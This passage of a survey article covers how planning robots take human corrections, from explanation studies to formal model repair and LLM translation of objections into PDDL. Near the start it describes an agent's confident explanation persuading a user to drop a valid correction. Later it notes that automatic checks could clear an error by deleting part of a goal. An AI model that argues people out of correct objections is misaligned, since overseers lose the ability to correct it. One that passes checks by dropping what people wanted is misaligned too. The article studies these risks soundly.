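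Participants in this experiment could not reply to the AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that future studies let people interrupt its reasoning to ask whether it has considered something they know. Being able to object might help people hold on to what they know, or it might give the AI another chance to argue.

When an agent's explanation persuades a user to drop a valid correction, the harm extends beyond a single bad decision. Suppose an experienced user starts to object that the faulty Fetch hasn't tucked its arm. The robot replies with a clear account of its route, its battery level and the conditions for driving, which are all satisfied according to its model. If she decides that the robot must know its own body best, she drops the objection. The robot then gets no correction to learn from, and it will leave its arm out on every later trip.

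An experiment could measure this danger by giving some participants a fact that contradicts the agent's model and counting how many still state that fact after hearing the agent's explanation. It would also need to include cases where the agent is right, because otherwise an explanation that made people object to everything would score well.

### Which explanations expose errors?

The best evidence supports explanations that give specific reasons a person can check one at a time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared several ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. People identified the exact step containing an error 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. The benefit of sources in the question-answering study also supports this approach, because sources let people compare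 an answer with outside information.

Making a claim checkable doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in a language model's answers about research papers with evidence. The interface reduced people's trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. Citations can also reassure people who don't examine them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported an answer. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who used evidence more tended to trust the AI less. This is only a correlation, and the distrust may have come first. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

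A robot can also state what it assumes about the world, as the wheelchair robot does with the drawer. None of the experiments described here tests this directly. The hiring study comes closest, because its participants learned what information the AI lacked. In the second half, their agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 percentage points when they saw no reasoning and by about 9 points when they did. But everyone received the extra rating and the warning together, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

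A third option is to contrast the agent's plan with the one the person expected. The Fetch could tell its user, "Your plan tucks the arm before driving, and mine doesn't because driving doesn't require it." This would reveal the precondition missing from the agent's model. The argument for this approach is strong, but the evidence is indirect, because the relevant experiments contrasted two answers chosen by the AI or the experimenters rather than by the person.

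Bansal and colleagues tried presenting the argument for the AI's second choice as well as its first, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. They also tried presenting the second argument only when the AI was unsure, which made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases. But doubting the AI wasn't enough, because people still had to work out the right answer themselves.

Palod and colleagues had a more promising result when they gave people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Their figures imply that people in this condition accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, the lowest share in any condition. They judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. People who read the model's full reasoning also scored 60.4%, but mainly because they accepted more of the correct answers. Arguments on both sides helped most when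 people doubted that they could solve the problem themselves, although this is also uncertain because the groups were small.

### Trust after a correction

Correcting an agent draws a person's attention to its mistakes, which may change how they judge it afterwards. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people to correct a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the system improved.

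The effect was weaker in a follow-up, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Its first experiment used data from 107 participants, some of it from the earlier study. Some participants only marked whether the system had found the faces in an image correctly, while others also redrew the boxes around them. Those who redrew the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in trust or estimated accuracy. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants reviewed a system that classified textbook passages, and some also corrected the words listed as reasons for each answer. These corrections had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy.

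The system's accuracy stayed at 80% in both text experiments, but people thought it improved from the first round to the last. Those who gave feedback had been told that the system would update, but it didn't use their feedback. So a person's impression that an agent has improved is poor evidence that their correction changed its model. EluciDebug marked each prediction that changed after a correction, and a robot could similarly show its user the old plan next to the new one.

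## How does the agent work out which part of its model is wrong?

A person who correctly tells the reversed Fetch that its plan will fail hasn't told it why. The robot's model lacks two preconditions of "move", the tucked arm and the crouch. But her objection alone would fit equally well if the model were wrong about picking up the block or putting it down.

Automated planning methods usually find and correct the fault in a single step. They search for a change that would make the model consistent with what the person has said, and the statement that has to change is the faulty one.

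### Repairing a model or learning a new one

An agent could also discard its model and learn a new one from examples. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) distinguishes learning from repair by where each starts. Learning starts from nothing, or from a model that a planner can read but that doesn't yet describe how actions change the world. Repair can start from a model that already produces plans, or even from one in daily use. The faulty Fetch can already plan a delivery with its model, which is mostly correct about blocks and places.

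Learning a model also tends to need far more information, such as many recorded plans, than repairing one. A repair may need only a few requirements for the new model to meet, so it suits a conversation, in which a person may offer one fact and then go back to her work.

Bercher and colleagues define repair as refining a model until it satisfies a set of constraints, and they deliberately leave the kind of constraint open. Those used so far match fairly well with things people say about plans. "You can do this" requires that some plan for the task exists. "This works" and "that fails" require the model to accept one plan and reject another. "There is no better way" requires a plan to be optimal. Model reconciliation uses this last constraint, but to repair the person's model rather than the agent's.

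### The formal problem

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) precisely define repair from plans in *Told You That Will Not Work*. The agent has a flawed model *D* and, for each task, some positive plans, which work in the world, and some negative plans, which the model allows but which fail in the world. Each negative plan comes with the position *i* of the first action that fails.

An edit adds one fact to the preconditions or effects of one action, or removes one. A set of edits δ turns *D* into a new model *D′*, and no edit in the set may undo another. The set is a solution if it meets two conditions:

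- every positive plan can be carried out in *D′* and reaches its goal
- in every negative plan, action *i* is the first one that *D′* does not allow.

The task is to find a solution with the smallest number of edits, |δ|.

These edits can mention only the objects that an action already involves. For example, "move" involves a starting point and a destination, so an edit could require the destination to be free, but it could not require a third place to be free. The edits also change only actions, so a robot that used them would never conclude that it had misrecorded where its arm was. Bercher and colleagues describe an older method that makes an unsolvable task solvable by changing only the facts about the starting situation. That method would suit the robot that mistook a closed drawer for an open one.

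Many different models usually satisfy the same constraints, so a solver needs a rule for choosing among them. Without such a rule, it could make any positive plan work by deleting all the preconditions of the plan's actions and adding the goal to the effects of the last action. Most researchers choose the model with the fewest edits, which keeps as much of the original as possible.

Bercher and colleagues discuss several other measures. A solver can represent two models as graphs and measure how much one must change to match the other. It can also compare the sets of plans that the models allow, because an edit that admits a missing plan may exclude plans that used to work. This comparison can require a lot of computation. Some researchers have used language models to estimate how likely an edit is. Bercher and colleagues consider this research to be at an early stage, and they warn that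 the smallest repair may not give the most desirable model.

### Repairing the Fetch

The reversed Fetch example shows how a person's statements narrow the choice of edits. To keep the example small, suppose the robot may only add "arm tucked" or "crouched" as a precondition of picking up, moving or putting down, which gives six possible edits. The robot starts with its arm out and its torso raised, and driving does not untuck the arm.

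The robot proposes to pick up the block, move, and put it down, and the person says, "That plan fails." Any one of the six edits would explain the failure. The plan never tucks the arm or lowers the torso, so whichever action gains the new precondition becomes impossible. Each repair takes a single edit, so the robot can't choose between them by counting edits.

She then gives the robot a plan that works: pick up, tuck, move, put down. If picking up required a tucked arm or a lowered torso, this plan would fail at its first step, because the tuck comes afterwards. That eliminates the two edits to picking up. The other four remain, because the robot has already tucked its arm and lowered its torso by the time it moves or puts down the block.

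Finally, she gives her reason: "Your arm must be tucked before you drive." This identifies both the action and the missing fact, so only one possible edit is left.

| What the robot has been told | Edits to "pick up" | Edits to "move" | Edits to "put down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-step plan fails | arm tucked, crouched | arm tucked, crouched | arm tucked, crouched | 6 |
| The plan with a tuck works | none | arm tucked, crouched | arm tucked, crouched | 4 |
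| The arm must be tucked before driving | none | arm tucked | none | 1 |

The person could have shortened this exchange by saying where the plan fails, as Lin and colleagues' definition requires. The agent would know from "You'll fall over when you drive off" that the plan fails at the second step, "move". Adding a precondition to picking up would make the plan fail earlier, and adding one to putting down would make it fail later, so only the two edits to "move" would fit the explanation.

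To choose between those two from plans alone, the robot would need a plan that includes either tucking or crouching, but not both. For example, it could learn that picking up the block, crouching, and driving off fails. A model in which driving required only a crouch would allow this plan, so the missing precondition must be the tucked arm. Her counter-explanation gives the robot the same information without the extra plan.

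The robot's own history could also supply positive plans. If it has ever picked up a block and put it down again without driving, that plan rules out every edit to picking up and putting down.

### A correct plan from an incorrect model

With the one remaining edit, the robot delivers the block safely, but its model still omits the crouch that driving requires. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, which hides the omission.

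The omission would matter, for example, if the robot's arm were already tucked, its torso were raised, and someone asked it to drive across the room. The repaired model would allow it to leave immediately, and it might topple. That failure would give the robot a new negative plan consisting of the single action "move". Of the six original edits, only adding "crouched" to "move" could explain the failure, because the arm was already tucked.

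This error was harder to find because the smallest repair was preferred. The true model is two edits away from the faulty one, but a single edit satisfied everything the person had said. A solver that minimises edits won't return the true model until further evidence rules out all the one-edit repairs.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) studies a robot that learns from plans demonstrated by a teacher who knows more about the task. If a demonstrated plan works in the robot's model and is as good as the robot's own best plan, the robot can't tell whether its model is complete, because the model may have a gap that this plan doesn't expose. More demonstrations can reveal more gaps, but some may remain even if the model agrees with every demonstration.

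Sharma and colleagues also show how a robot can learn from a plan even when nobody has objected. They assume that the teacher's plans are optimal, so a step that seems unnecessary suggests that the robot's model is missing something. In the faulty model, the three-step and four-step Fetch plans both work, so tucking the arm looks unnecessary. If the robot assumed that the person was efficient, it could suspect a missing precondition before she objected, and it would arrive at the same four edits. It would be misled if she had tucked the arm out of habit.

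Sharma and colleagues' own examples are harder because the robot has no term for the missing fact. In one, a robot packs items into boxes with a model that doesn't distinguish fragile items from sturdy ones, so it may stack something on a fragile item. Rearranging the model's existing facts won't fix this. Their method can add new facts, but then infinitely many models fit the same demonstrations. It therefore searches for the models with the fewest additions and changes.

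### How conflicts guide the search

A robot can easily try six edits one at a time. A larger model may allow a thousand possible edits, and a repair may need several of them together. If it needs three, there are about 166 million possible combinations.

Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, use each failure of a plan to narrow the search. Their program works with positive plans only. When such a plan fails in the model, the program collects the edits that could fix that failure. Any successful repair must contain at least one of them. Lin and colleagues call this collection a conflict, and their program uses conflicts in a repeating cycle:

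1. It chooses the smallest set of edits that contains at least one from every conflict found so far.
2. It applies these edits to the original model and simulates the plan.
3. If the plan works, it stops. Otherwise, it finds the first action that the model doesn't allow and a fact that this action lacks. The edits that could supply the fact, or remove the need for it, become a new conflict.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an abstract example, restated here with household names in place of their letters. A robot is cleaning a kitchen, and a plan known to work is to rinse the cloth, wipe the table, rinse the cloth again, and wipe the chairs. Both kinds of wiping require a wet cloth, and wiping the chairs also requires a clean table. The robot's model has two errors. It omits the fact that rinsing the cloth makes it wet, and it includes a false effect, that rinsing the cloth makes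 the table dirty again.

| Round | Edits tried | Where the plan fails | Edits in the new conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | wiping the table, because the cloth is dry | rinsing wets the cloth; wiping the table needs no wet cloth |
| 2 | wiping the table needs no wet cloth | wiping the chairs, because the cloth is dry | rinsing wets the cloth; wiping the table wets the cloth; wiping the chairs needs no wet cloth |
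| 3 | rinsing wets the cloth | wiping the chairs, because the table is dirty | these include: rinsing leaves the table clean; wiping the chairs needs no clean table |
| 4 | rinsing wets the cloth and leaves the table clean | nowhere | none |

The program chose poorly in round 2, but the resulting failure gave it a second conflict. Only the correct edit appears in both conflicts, so the program never had to try the other combinations.

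This method also guarantees that the final repair is as small as possible. Every successful repair contains at least one edit from each conflict, so none can be smaller than the smallest set of edits that does this.

But there can be more than one smallest repair. In round 4, the program could instead have removed the requirement that the table be clean before the chairs are wiped. That repair also takes two edits and makes the plan work. Nothing in the plan favors either repair, but someone who knows the kitchen can easily tell which is right.

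### How well the search works

Lin and colleagues tested the program on 38 standard planning models, after inserting errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of each model's actions. A planner supplied plans that worked in the original models. The researchers report that the program found an optimal repair for all but one of the flawed models within a second. According to the detailed results, this applies to the 5,460 cases in which the repaired model had to satisfy one plan. Cases with several plans took longer on average.

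Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026) found more exceptions in an independent test, reported in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*. They ran the program on 4,655 of the single-plan cases, using a computer with less memory, and 32 were still unsolved after 60 seconds. Their own method, which uses a general constraint solver, left seven unsolved but was usually slower. Both programs solved more than 99% of the cases, and most repairs were fast enough for a conversation.

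A fast repair can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so they could check whether the edits corrected them. About 73% of the edits corrected an inserted error in cases with one plan, and 76% did in cases with several. They caution against judging the program by these figures, because in practice nobody knows what the errors are, and the person who wrote the model can only decide which repair she prefers.

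A correct plan doesn't always reveal an error. In 1,499 of the independent test's 4,655 cases, nearly a third, the plan already worked in the flawed model, so the program had nothing to repair. Most of those models presumably still contained errors.

### Learning from plans that fail

The faulty Fetch has the same problem. Its model already allows the robot to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, so the 2023 program would leave the model unchanged. The program also couldn't make the right edit, which is to add a precondition. It never adds preconditions because they can't make a positive plan succeed.

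Negative plans expose errors of this kind, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues extended the search to include them. If the model still allows the action that should fail, the new program collects the edits that could prevent it. An edit can add a precondition that doesn't hold at that point, or change an earlier action's effects so that an existing precondition no longer holds. These edits form a conflict, and the cycle continues as before.

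An edit can also make a negative plan fail too early. The program then treats the steps before the intended failure as a positive plan and looks for edits that would make them work again. Some conflicts are therefore conditional, meaning that if a repair contains one set of edits, it must also contain at least one edit from another set.

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues damaged three models by hand, mainly by removing preconditions. In one model, a robot's gripper no longer had to be free before it picked something up. Given both positive and negative plans, the program corrected every error in all three models and made no mistaken edits. Given only positive plans, it found no repair for two of the models, because every plan that worked in the original model still worked in the damaged one.

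The results were weaker in the other experiment, which used 15 standard models with random errors. Some errors made the models too permissive, and others made them too strict.

| Average over the 15 models | Positive plans only | Positive and negative plans |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors that the program corrected | 26% | 44% |
| Edits that corrected an inserted error | 70% | 67% |

These averages come from the paper's results for the individual models. Negative plans helped the program find more of the errors, but on average its edits were no more reliable. The edits were right more often in five models, less often in seven and equally often in three, so Lin and colleagues' claim of an improvement in over half the models is true only if ties count. They attribute the declines to chance, because the solver chooses arbitrarily among equally small repairs.

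Even with negative plans, the program left more than half of the errors uncorrected on average. In a model of a tidying robot, all its edits were right, but 83% of the errors remained. Given 62 positive and 120 negative plans for a model of the card game FreeCell, far more than a person would provide in conversation, it still missed 45% of the errors.

### Objections that cover many plans

People often object by stating a general rule, such as "Always tuck your arm before you first drive." This rule applies to an unlimited number of plans, so no finite list of positive and negative plans can express it. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) extends the repair problem to cover such rules, written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

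In this notation, the rule about the Fetch could be `¬(¬tuck U move)`, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The part in brackets describes a plan in which the robot moves without tucking first, and the outer ¬ excludes such plans.

A constraint combines a pattern like this with a starting situation, a goal, and one of four requirements. The examples show how each requirement might apply to the Fetch.

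| Type of constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Every sequence of actions with the pattern works | "However often you tuck before driving, the delivery will work" |
| Negative | No sequence with the pattern works | "You can't deliver anything if you never tuck your arm" |
| Existential | At least one sequence with the pattern works | "There's a way to deliver this that includes a tuck" |
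| Universal | Every plan that works has the pattern | "Any plan that works will tuck the arm before it first drives" |

Suppose the robot treats the rule as a universal constraint, and that it starts with its arm out and has no particular goal. Of the six edits, only adding "arm tucked" as a precondition of "move" satisfies the rule. New preconditions on picking up or putting down would still let the robot drive without doing either. If moving required only a crouch, the robot could crouch and then drive with its arm out.

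The agent can therefore identify the same edit from one general rule as from the person's objection, working plan and reason together. It still doesn't learn from the rule that driving requires a crouch.

### How hard repair is

More expressive constraints can make repair harder to compute. Sheng and Bercher classify how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether some set of at most *k* edits satisfies all the constraints. Their results cover models in which every fact is already about specific objects.

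| What the constraints describe | Positive | Negative | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of plans | NP | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| A pattern over plans of limited length | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | NP | PSPACE |
| A pattern over plans of any length | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Each entry means the problem is among the hardest in its class. For the problems marked NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed repair, but no known method always finds one quickly. This is true even with a single positive plan. Lin and colleagues proved that repair is just as hard with only negative plans. Each failure can have several possible missing preconditions, and finding the smallest set that accounts for all the failures is a well-known hard problem.

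For problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a repair can be hard, because a short pattern may describe exponentially many plans and the computer must check that none breaks the constraint. Problems marked PSPACE are as hard as planning itself. Universal constraints are in PSPACE even when the pattern is a short list of plans, because checking that every plan obeys a rule means searching for one that doesn't.

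A person can make a model repair easier to compute by giving the agent a plan that ought to work. According to Bercher and colleagues, repairing a model so that an unsolvable task becomes solvable is PSPACE-complete if the agent has no such plan and NP-complete if it has one.

These are worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. For example, repair from one positive plan is NP-complete, but programs solve most of the benchmark problems in under a second. Sheng and Bercher's paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent could apply a general rule in practice.

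### Prepared plans and live objections

The experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot had no human participants. A planner produced the plans, which gave correct information about the original models. In their 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues envision someone writing a planning model who supplies plans much as a programmer supplies test cases. The program suggests a repair, the person rejects anything implausible, and the process repeats. This is a kind of dialogue, but it takes place in an editor with someone who can read the model.

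Bercher and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that helps people make planning decisions. It explains its plans through model reconciliation and lets the user override parts of the model mentioned in the explanation. The planner may have better information than the user about some of these parts, so the two can discuss which are valid. The explanation directs the user's attention to part of the model, and the user decides whether it is wrong.

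D3WA+ is a tool for people who build planning models. When a task has no solution, the tool removes details from it to find the simplest version that still can't be solved. The person then has less to inspect, which makes the error easier to find.

Lin and colleagues' 2025 method works only if it is given the step where a plan fails. Unlike the prepared plans, live objections may not identify that step. Lin and colleagues suggest that a robot could find it by simulating the plan or carrying it out. Either would work for a failed grasp, but carrying out a plan that makes the robot topple over could damage it.

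People also leave out details. Someone might tell a robot to pick something up, tuck its arm and drive somewhere, without naming the object or the place. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot's method can use such a plan as long as it lists the actions in order. They tested it on 440 plans of at most 15 actions, with a limit of 15 minutes each. When a third of the details were missing, it solved all 440, compared with 275 for an earlier method that searches just as thoroughly. When all the details were missing, it solved 437 and the earlier method solved 102. So it may be practical to repair a model from a vague plan, although the more details a person omits, the more ways there are to satisfy the plan.

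People can also contradict themselves. If someone says on Monday that a plan works and on Tuesday that it fails in the same situation, no model can be consistent with both statements. Lin and colleagues note that their 2025 search never stops when no repair exists, so a robot would need another way to recognise the contradiction and ask about it.

People can also be wrong, but these repair methods treat every plan they receive as a requirement the new model must meet. If a person mistakenly insisted that the Fetch would fail even with its arm tucked, the 2025 program would look for the smallest edit to the model that made the safe plan impossible.

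## How do ordinary words become a change to a formal model?

Repair programs work on plans and rules in formal notation, but people object in ordinary sentences. Someone who tells the Fetch robot that it will fall over probably can't write a precondition in PDDL, or check one that a program has written. Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models to translate between people's words and planning models. The wheelchair robot uses one to match a user's words to an entry in its record of the scene. Changing what an action requires or causes is harder, because the language model has to identify the right action, the right fact and how widely the change should apply.

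### GPT-4 as interpreter

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced this approach in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. Their system begins without a planning model. A person describes the setting and each of the agent's skills in a few sentences, and the system then works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes the preconditions and effects of one action at a time. It invents the facts it needs, describes each one in English, and can reuse them in later actions.
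2. GPT-4 goes through all the actions again with the full list of facts. It may not consider that a cupboard can be shut, for example, until it has written the action for opening one.
3. A validator, a program that checks PDDL, finds errors of syntax and sends GPT-4 a message about each.
4. The system translates the model into English, and a person reads it and says what is wrong.
5. The system replays the dialogue in which GPT-4 wrote the faulty action, adds the person's correction, and has GPT-4 rewrite the action.

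The correction changes the planning model, so it applies to every later plan. Someone who instead corrects a language model's plans one by one may have to repeat the correction whenever the same mistake appears in a slightly different task.

Guan and colleagues tested the system in May 2023 on three domains: a one-armed household robot, package transport by truck and plane (Logistics), and changing a car's wheel (Tyreworld).

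| | Household | Logistics | Tyreworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 22 | 6 | 13 |
| Errors in GPT-4's model | 53 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors in GPT-3.5 Turbo's model | at least 218 | 38 | at least 94 |
| Tasks solved by a planner with GPT-4's corrected model | 95% | 100% | not tested |
| Tasks solved by GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% | not tested |
| Tasks solved by GPT-4 with a validator's feedback | 48% | 33% | not tested |

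Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were in syntax, although simple scripts had already caught the most basic mistakes. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. In the action for picking something up, GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing else is stacked on top, even when it had a way to express stacking. In the action for mashing food, it stated that the food both was and wasn't in the blender afterwards.

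Graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors and supplied the corrections. One correction read, "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed." GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. Of the three extra messages, one repeated a correction and two addressed new errors that GPT-4 had introduced. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fix all the errors and sometimes added more.

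GPT-4 could therefore turn a clear correction into the right edit, but the experiment doesn't show that untrained people could supply such corrections. The students knew what a missing effect was and could name it, while a cook might just say, "You can't pick it up once it's mashed." Guan and colleagues do report that GPT-4 understood feedback worded in various ways.

They also suggest, but did not test, a way to help people find errors. If the planner can't find a plan, the system asks the person for one that should work and runs it in the model. It then translates into English the actions up to the first one that the model doesn't allow, which narrows her search to a few actions. If the planner finds a plan that she rejects, the error is probably a missing precondition or effect in one of the plan's actions, and she can point out which action looks wrong.

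The planning results suggest that correcting the model works better than correcting each plan. The planner's few failures on the 48 tasks all came from mistakes in translating the person's goal into PDDL. GPT-4 did much worse planning by itself, even with an English description of every action. It improved when a validator told it which conditions its plans violated, up to eight times per task, but it often repeated the same plan. These results are for GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models may plan much better.

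### Automatic checks

Reading every action takes time, and later researchers tried to replace some of this work with automatic feedback. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, used a program to check GPT-4's drafts for 15 kinds of inconsistency and suggest remedies. They ran it five times on each of five domains. The simplest domain needed two or three rounds of correction. The hardest, Tyreworld, needed about nine, and in four of its five runs the goal still could not be reached in the finished model.

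A model can pass such checks for the wrong reason. When no action can achieve part of the goal, the program suggests removing that part if it isn't necessary, adding it to an action's effects, or writing a new action. Any of these would clear the error, but removing part of the goal might drop something the person wanted. Smirnov and colleagues leave the final check to a human.

Language models of the time could not take over that last check. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write planning models from English descriptions. Human annotators and a language model independently judged whether each planning model contained errors of meaning. The judging model's accuracy was 55.0%, close to random guessing, and its recall was 45.0%, so it missed more than half of the errors. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is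 chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models on 101 domains. A validator gave feedback on syntax, and no person corrected the results. After up to three rounds of feedback, the validator accepted 89.1% of the formal models DeepSeek-R1 wrote, up from 72.3%. The F1 score for their preconditions, which compares them with those in a correct model, rose only from 57.6% to 65.0%. Rejected models appear to score zero, so this improvement probably came mostly from the validator accepting more models, not from more accurate preconditions.

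The language models did better when the English descriptions stated each action's preconditions and effects. This is encouraging for correction by dialogue, because a counter-explanation states a precondition or effect directly, so the interpreter has less to infer.

### Searching for useful feedback

Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, studied which feedback helps most. Their programs produced two kinds of message. One shows where a plan known to work fails in the new model. The other uses landmarks, which are sets of actions. Every working plan must include at least one action from each set. If the Fetch starts a delivery with its arm out, tucking the arm is a landmark, so a plan that omits it reveals an error. A person might convey this by saying, "You'll have to tuck your arm at some point."

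In some runs, the system chose a message at random, had the language model revise the planning model in response, and repeated the process with the revised model. In others, it tried several messages, kept the resulting models, and continued from the most promising one, favouring models in which more of the known plans worked.

Oswald and colleagues tested these methods with three language models on eight domains, some of which they had designed themselves so that the language models could not have seen them in training. They ran each combination 20 times. To score a planning model, they compared its plans with those of the correct model:

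score = ½ × (share of the correct model's plans that work in the new model + share of the new model's plans that work in the correct model)

The two shares help distinguish models that are too strict from models that are too permissive. Rejecting plans that should work lowers the first share, and producing plans that fail lowers the second. The reversed Fetch model is too permissive because it omits the preconditions for driving. Suppose the correct model supplies the correct four-step plan for the comparison, and the faulty model supplies both that plan and the three-step plan without a tuck. The shares are then 100% and 50%, so the faulty model scores 75%, even though it may make the robot topple.

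With GPT-5 mini, the average score was 54% without feedback, 71% with randomly chosen landmark messages, and 72% when the system searched among them. Search usually helped a little, but in a domain about lifts, with both kinds of feedback, it averaged 70% while random choice averaged 93%. The number of perfect scores rose from 17 in 160 runs without feedback to 35 with random landmark messages. That was the most for any method with GPT-5 mini, so most runs still ended with a flawed model.

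All the feedback came from programs with access to the correct model. In a home, a person would have to supply the plans and landmarks. Oswald and colleagues list studies with non-expert users as future work.

### Repair by a language model alone

A language model can also repair a planning model without a separate search program. In August 2026, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested 15 language models, nearly all open-weight, on 12 standard planning models containing random errors. One prompt included only the faulty model and asked for edits based on what its names mean. For example, an action called "unlock" probably needs a key. The other prompt also included plans known to work and plans known to fail. No person gave feedback in either case.

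They compared the results with those of the 2025 search program by Lin and colleagues, which ignores the meaning of names.

| | Search program | GLM 5.2, without plans | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that corrected an inserted error | 69% | 93% | 85% |
| Inserted errors corrected | 41% | 83% | 83% |
| Known plans that came out as they should | 100% | 82% | 92% |

The language models in the table corrected twice as many errors as the search program and made fewer mistaken edits. This gain is recent. With the simpler prompt and default settings, the best language model from 2025 had an F1 score of 0.53, and the best from 2026 had 0.85. The near-chance result in *TEXT2WORLD* may therefore be out of date, although repairing a formal model is a different task from judging one.

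But unlike the search program, the language models could not guarantee that a repair agreed with the known plans. In a domain based on a solitaire card game, only 6% of the plans came out as they should after either language model's repair. One remaining error can spoil many plans, even when a set of edits looks almost entirely right. Each test was also run only once. The planning models are public, so the language models may have reproduced some of the answers from their training data.

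Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose combining the two methods, so that a language model ranks the plausible edits and a search program makes sure the chosen edits fit every plan. They have not yet built this system.

Some errors can't be found from names alone. The word "move", for example, doesn't suggest that the Fetch robot must lower its torso first. That requirement comes from the robot's body, and a language model may miss it unless someone mentions it. People's corrections are therefore likely to matter most for facts specific to one robot or one home.

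### One sentence and four edits

An interpreter can misunderstand a correct objection. Suppose the Fetch has a correct model of driving and is about to deliver a block to the kitchen. A person tells it, "You can't take that into the kitchen, the floor's wet," meaning that the wheels might slip.

The robot's model has no term for a dry floor, so the interpreter has to add one. It should then make "move" require a dry destination and record that the kitchen isn't currently dry. The new precondition should stay in the model, but the record of the kitchen should change once the floor dries. The table compares this edit with three mistaken ones.

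| What the interpreter changes | What the robot does afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Move" requires a dry destination, and the kitchen isn't dry now | Stays out of the kitchen until the floor dries |
| "Put down" requires a dry place, and the kitchen isn't dry now | Won't leave the block in the kitchen, but will still drive in on other errands |
| "Move" can never have the kitchen as its destination | Stays out of the kitchen even after the floor dries |
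| "Move" requires a dry destination, but the model doesn't list any room as dry | Can't drive anywhere |

In all four cases, the robot cancels the delivery, so the person may think it has understood her. The mistakes appear only in later tasks.

**The wrong action.** In the second row, the interpreter has changed "put down" instead of "move". The robot can check for this by reading the change back to the person. "Before I put something down, the place must be dry" would reveal the mistake, but "I can't take the block into the kitchen while the floor is wet" would not, because it is true of both edits. The robot should produce the sentence from the edited model, because a paraphrase of the person's own words would sound right even if the interpreter had changed the wrong action.

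Reading the change back doesn't help if she misses the mistake or if the translation into English is wrong. Guan and colleagues warn that a person may accidentally approve an incorrect model. She may also approve a change that is correct but incomplete, like the one-edit repair of the reversed Fetch.

In the third row, the scope is wrong because a remark about today's floor has become a permanent ban. Some systems avoid this problem by leaving the world model unchanged. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) translates a person's sentence into new costs or intermediate goals for the planner. On tasks where the original planner had failed, this raised the success rate to 81% with one correction and 93% with two. But a robot that changes only its costs doesn't learn that the floor is wet, or that wet floors are a problem elsewhere.

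Replaying known plans can reveal a rule that is too broad. If the robot delivered something to the kitchen last week, when the floor was dry, the ban would make that plan fail. The robot must have stored the plan's starting situation, including the dry floor. This check won't help if the robot has never been to the kitchen, and it misses rules that are too narrow. If the interpreter cancelled only today's delivery, every old plan would still work, but the robot would learn nothing about wet floors. Asking "Is that just for today?" might be a quicker way to find out how broad the rule should be.

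**A broken model.** In the fourth row, the new precondition is right, but the robot can no longer go anywhere. PDDL normally treats any fact missing from the starting situation as false, so a room not listed as dry counts as wet. The interpreter could have avoided this by recording which rooms are wet and requiring the destination not to be wet. Replaying almost any delivery would expose the mistake.

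A validator would not catch this error, because the edited model is valid PDDL. It would catch a cruder one, such as using "dry" without declaring it or applying it to the wrong type of object. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) show how much can get past automatic checks in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They used GPT-4.1 mini to translate English into the starting situation, the goal and sometimes a quantity to optimise. The actions were already correct. Their system accepted a translation only if it passed a validator, a planner could solve it, and a language model acting as a critic approved it.

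On problems involving time or numbers, the system accepted 73% of the translations when the prompt included a worked example, but only 7% matched the reference version exactly. Different PDDL can describe the same task, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. Still, on one set of simpler problems, the share that matched fell from 67% to 57% as the system repaired its translations in response to its own feedback.

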